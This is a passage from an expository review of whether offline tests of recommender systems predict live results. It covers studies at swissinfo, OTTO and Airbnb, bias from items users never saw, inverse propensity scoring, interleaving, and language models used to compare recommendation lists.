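In the most extreme example, *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014) reports that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst with live readers. Recommenders that built a profile of each reader in real time raised the click rate by up to 35% in the live test. Readers may have been able to find the popular stories without help, in which case recommending those stories would predict many recorded clicks correctly but add little to what people read.

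*A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations*, a study of research-paper recommendations, also found that the two kinds of test often contradicted each other. One possible explanation is that the people in the old data differ from those in the live test. *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms* (Stella, Rossetti and Zanker, 2016) ruled this out by using the same participants for both tests, and the rankings still clearly disagreed.

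Later results are more encouraging. In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (2019), Gruson, Chandar and colleagues corrected for biases in the recorded data and found that offline results correlated well with A/B tests. They concluded that offline tests can, with high probability, identify the best candidates for a live test, which is a more modest task than replacing the live test.

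Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, measured how offline scores relate to live results at the online shop OTTO. They used a single model to serve several groups of customers, with a different balance of offline scores for each group. They compared the groups to see which scores rose and fell with live results, and found significant relationships with clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold. A company that has done this once knows which offline score to watch, at least until its products or customers change.

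These five studies show that offline tests can rank the wrong recommender first, and that correcting for how the data were generated can help. They can't be combined into a general success rate because they used different products, offline scores and live outcomes, and because a surprising disagreement between offline and live results may be easier to publish than routine agreement.

### An item the user never saw is not an item she rejected

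A major source of bias in offline tests is how they treat missing data. A typical test hides some of the items a user liked, asks the recommender for a list, and counts how many hidden items it contains. Every other item on the list counts as a mistake. But Otero and Parapar (2026) point out in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* that the user may never have come across most of those items.

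Suppose an offline test hides five films that a user liked and scores each recommender by the share of its suggestions that are among them. Recommender A suggests ten films, including two of the hidden ones, and she would dislike the other eight. Recommender B also suggests ten films, including only one of the hidden ones, but she would love six others that she has never heard of. The test gives A 20% and B 10%. If she could watch every suggested film and the score counted all the ones she liked, A would get 20% and B 70%.

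The mistake tends to favour popular items because more people have seen them and left a record. A recommender that sticks to well-known films therefore scores higher than one that finds good obscure ones, even if users would prefer the second. Otero and Parapar propose filling the gaps with a language model that writes a description of the user's tastes and then judges the films the user left no record for. This leaves fewer gaps, but the new labels are only as accurate as the inferred preferences, so they can't provide independent evidence that the inference works.

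Held-out pairs largely avoid this problem when the user saw both responses and chose one, but constructed pairs may not. In Pref-LaMP, for example, the researchers whose preferences are being inferred had never turned down the titles marked as dispreferred.

In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) tested how much missing data affects offline rankings of recommenders. They ranked recommenders first with a standard offline test on sparse data, where each user has reacted to only part of the catalogue, and then with much denser feedback from a smaller group of users. They repeated the standard test with different lists of candidate items, list lengths and definitions of a liked item.

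| | MovieLens | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse data | 32 million film ratings | Viewing data from 7,176 users of a short-video app |
| Dense feedback | 51 users' interest in films suggested by several recommenders | Viewing data from 1,411 users on almost all of 3,327 videos |
| Recommender versions ranked | 97 | 123 |
| Kendall's tau between the rankings | −0.08 to 0.43 | −0.59 to −0.17 |

A tau of 0.43 means the two tests put about 71% of pairs of recommenders in the same order. A tau of −0.59 means they agreed on only about 21%, so the reverse of the offline ranking would have been far more accurate. No version of the standard test produced a positive correlation on KuaiRec.

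On MovieLens, the best test design depended on the goal. Ranking 1,000 candidates drawn in proportion to their popularity best predicted which recommenders put very interesting films in the top ten, with a tau of 0.29. For the top 100, the same design had a tau of only 0.18, while ranking all the films gave 0.43. The recommender that did best for the top ten with dense feedback came 40th in the standard test that best predicted the dense-feedback ranking.

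Unseen items probably contributed to the reversal on KuaiRec, though Parajuli and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. The standard test hid only five videos per user at a time, among roughly 9,000 candidates. Some recommenders scored almost zero because they rarely suggested any of those five, yet with nearly complete viewing data they were among the best. The researchers also treated viewing time as a rating and could not split the data by date, which may have contributed to the reversal.

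The dense feedback records interest in a film or how long someone watched a video, and neither guarantees that the user was glad to get the recommendation. This feedback isn't a live test either, so the study measures only the error that missing data causes, and a live test could reveal other errors.

### Reweighting old reactions

Inverse propensity scoring tries to estimate a new system's live result from reactions to the old one. It gives more weight to reactions to responses that the new system would produce more often, and less to the rest. For n recorded responses,

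estimated online reward = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × P_new(yᵢ | xᵢ) / P_old(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where rᵢ is the user's reaction to response yᵢ, and the two probabilities are how likely each system is to give that response to prompt xᵢ.

Suppose an old assistant gives a short answer 80% of the time and a detailed one 20% of the time, at random. A new version reverses these shares. The company has reactions from 100 users of the old version:

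| Answer | Users | Satisfied | Weight | Satisfied × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 32 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 8 |
| Detailed | 20 | 14 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 56 |

The old version satisfied 46% of its users, and the estimate for the new one is (8 + 56) / 100 = 64%. This is correct if users keep reacting the same way, since 20% × 40% + 80% × 70% = 64%. But most of the estimate comes from only 20 people, and if one more of them had been satisfied, it would have been 4 percentage points higher.

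The method works only if the old system had some chance of giving every response the new one might give, and if the company knows those probabilities. Zhang, Gao and colleagues explain that these probabilities are hard to obtain in a complex search system. Long lists are a further problem because there are about 10³⁰ ways to arrange ten songs out of 1,000, so the old system will have shown almost none of the lists that a new one might produce. Researchers can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias, or combine the method with a model that predicts reactions.

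For long text, the weights become unmanageable. An assistant's probability of writing a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so small differences multiply. If the old assistant chooses between two words with equal probability at every step of a 200-word response, and the new one picks one of them 60% of the time, each word multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. A typical response from the old assistant, with 100 words of each kind, gets a weight of 0.017. A typical response from the new one, with 120 of the words it picks more often, gets a weight of 56, but the old assistant rarely writes such a response.

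In this example, a million recorded reactions are worth about as much as 390 reactions to the new assistant. If responses were 20 words long, they would be worth about 456,000. Real assistants choose among thousands of tokens, and a new preference description can change the probabilities of those tokens by much more than in this example. The method is therefore better suited to choosing between a few fixed options, such as a short or a detailed answer, than to evaluating everything an assistant writes.

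### Showing each user a mix of both systems

Interleaving is a live test that needs far fewer users than an A/B test. Each user gets a single list with items from the two systems being compared, and the company counts how often users choose each system's items.

Airbnb uses a version in which the two systems take turns adding listings, like captains picking teams. A coin toss decides which system goes first, so both have an equal chance of the higher position. Suppose the current ranking starts with listings a, b, c, d, e, the new one starts with b, c, a, f, g, and the current system wins the toss. It adds a, and the new system adds b. The next available listing is c for both, so c goes on the list without counting for either. The current system then adds d and the new one adds f. The user sees a, b, c, d, f. The new system gets a point if she books b or f, and the current one gets a point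 for a or d.

Interleaving tests both systems on the same user with the same needs, so differences between users matter much less than in an A/B test. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) shows that interleaving has another advantage when users decide whether to leave based on how relevant the items are. People who see only the worse list may still click on something in it. In an interleaved list, they may find a better item from the other system first and leave. The worse system then loses clicks it would otherwise have received, which makes interleaving more reliable than an A/B test.

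Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that interleaving needed about a fiftieth as much traffic as an A/B test. If the same held for the satisfaction example, 14,400 users would be enough instead of 720,000. Interleaving detected the harm from the random listing using one day's data from a fraction of users.

In 29 cases where Airbnb ran both tests, they agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their effect sizes had a correlation of 0.6. With so few cases, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 92%, and some of the disagreements may be errors in the A/B tests. Still, even a live method with real users and real bookings did not always match the A/B tests, which suggests that perfect agreement is too much to expect from an offline test.

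Interleaving failed in one test of a new ranking that moved some listings up to serve a second goal. The A/B test showed no loss of bookings, but interleaving showed a large loss because users saw the promoted listings next to more attractive ones from the current system. Similarly, a user who sees two complete responses from an assistant side by side may reject one that she would have been happy with on its own.

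Interleaving shows which system users prefer, but not how much more they listen or spend, so Schultzberg and Ottens suggest using it to choose candidates for an A/B test. It also requires systems that produce lists, which can be mixed. Alternating sentences from two answers to a medical question, for example, would produce an answer that neither system would have given.

Airbnb's second method avoids mixing by showing each user one system's list while the other system ranks the same listings in the background. If a user books a listing that was third on the list she saw and would have been fifteenth on the other, the system she saw gets credit. The main score from this method had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results across 30 experiments and needed about a fifteenth of the traffic. More sensitive scores needed as little as a hundredth. But the method only works if both systems can rank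 the item the user chose. This is a problem for written answers, because the other assistant would usually have produced a different text, and there is no record of how the user would have reacted to it.

### Letting language models compare lists

Bonin and colleagues propose adding a step between offline estimates and live experiments. A language model reads which items a user has liked and picks which of two lists of ten songs or news stories suits the user better. To reduce the effect of the order of the two lists, they ask six times, swap the lists in half of the questions, and take the majority answer.

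The best model agreed with the "correct" answer in 66% of comparisons. The researchers calculated that answer from logs using a formula and didn't ask users which list they preferred. The formula mainly scored how well a list matched items the user had interacted with, with some credit for variety, rarity and unexpected finds. The same model also often rated a list worse than an identical copy.

They then ranked six recommenders, using three versions of the formula:

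| Method | Tau when accuracy matters most | Tau with equal weights | Tau when variety matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.80 | – | −0.40 |
| A variant designed for lists | 1.00 | – | −0.20 |
| Language model | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The language model's results are more stable, as the researchers emphasise, but even its best rankings put only 70% of pairs of recommenders in the right order, and when accuracy mattered most it did no better than guessing. None of these correlations is statistically significant with six recommenders. In a larger comparison of 30 versions, the reversal for inverse propensity scoring was significant, and the language model was again more stable. The results suggest that a team should avoid judging a system built for variety by clicks from one built for accuracy, but they give little support for using a language model when accuracy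 is the goal.

Bonin and colleagues found that the size of the gap in quality between two lists correlated negatively (−0.69 to −0.50) with whether the model picked the better one. They interpret this as a sign of a reliable judge. Taken literally, it means that the model was wrong more often when one list was much better, and errors of this kind can make a method with high pair accuracy worse than a coin toss. The minus sign may be a mistake, but anyone who wants to use the method should check.

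Bonin and colleagues present their method as a way to choose candidates for live tests, not as a replacement for those tests. They looked for public data that would let them compare the model's choices with a real A/B test but found none suitable.
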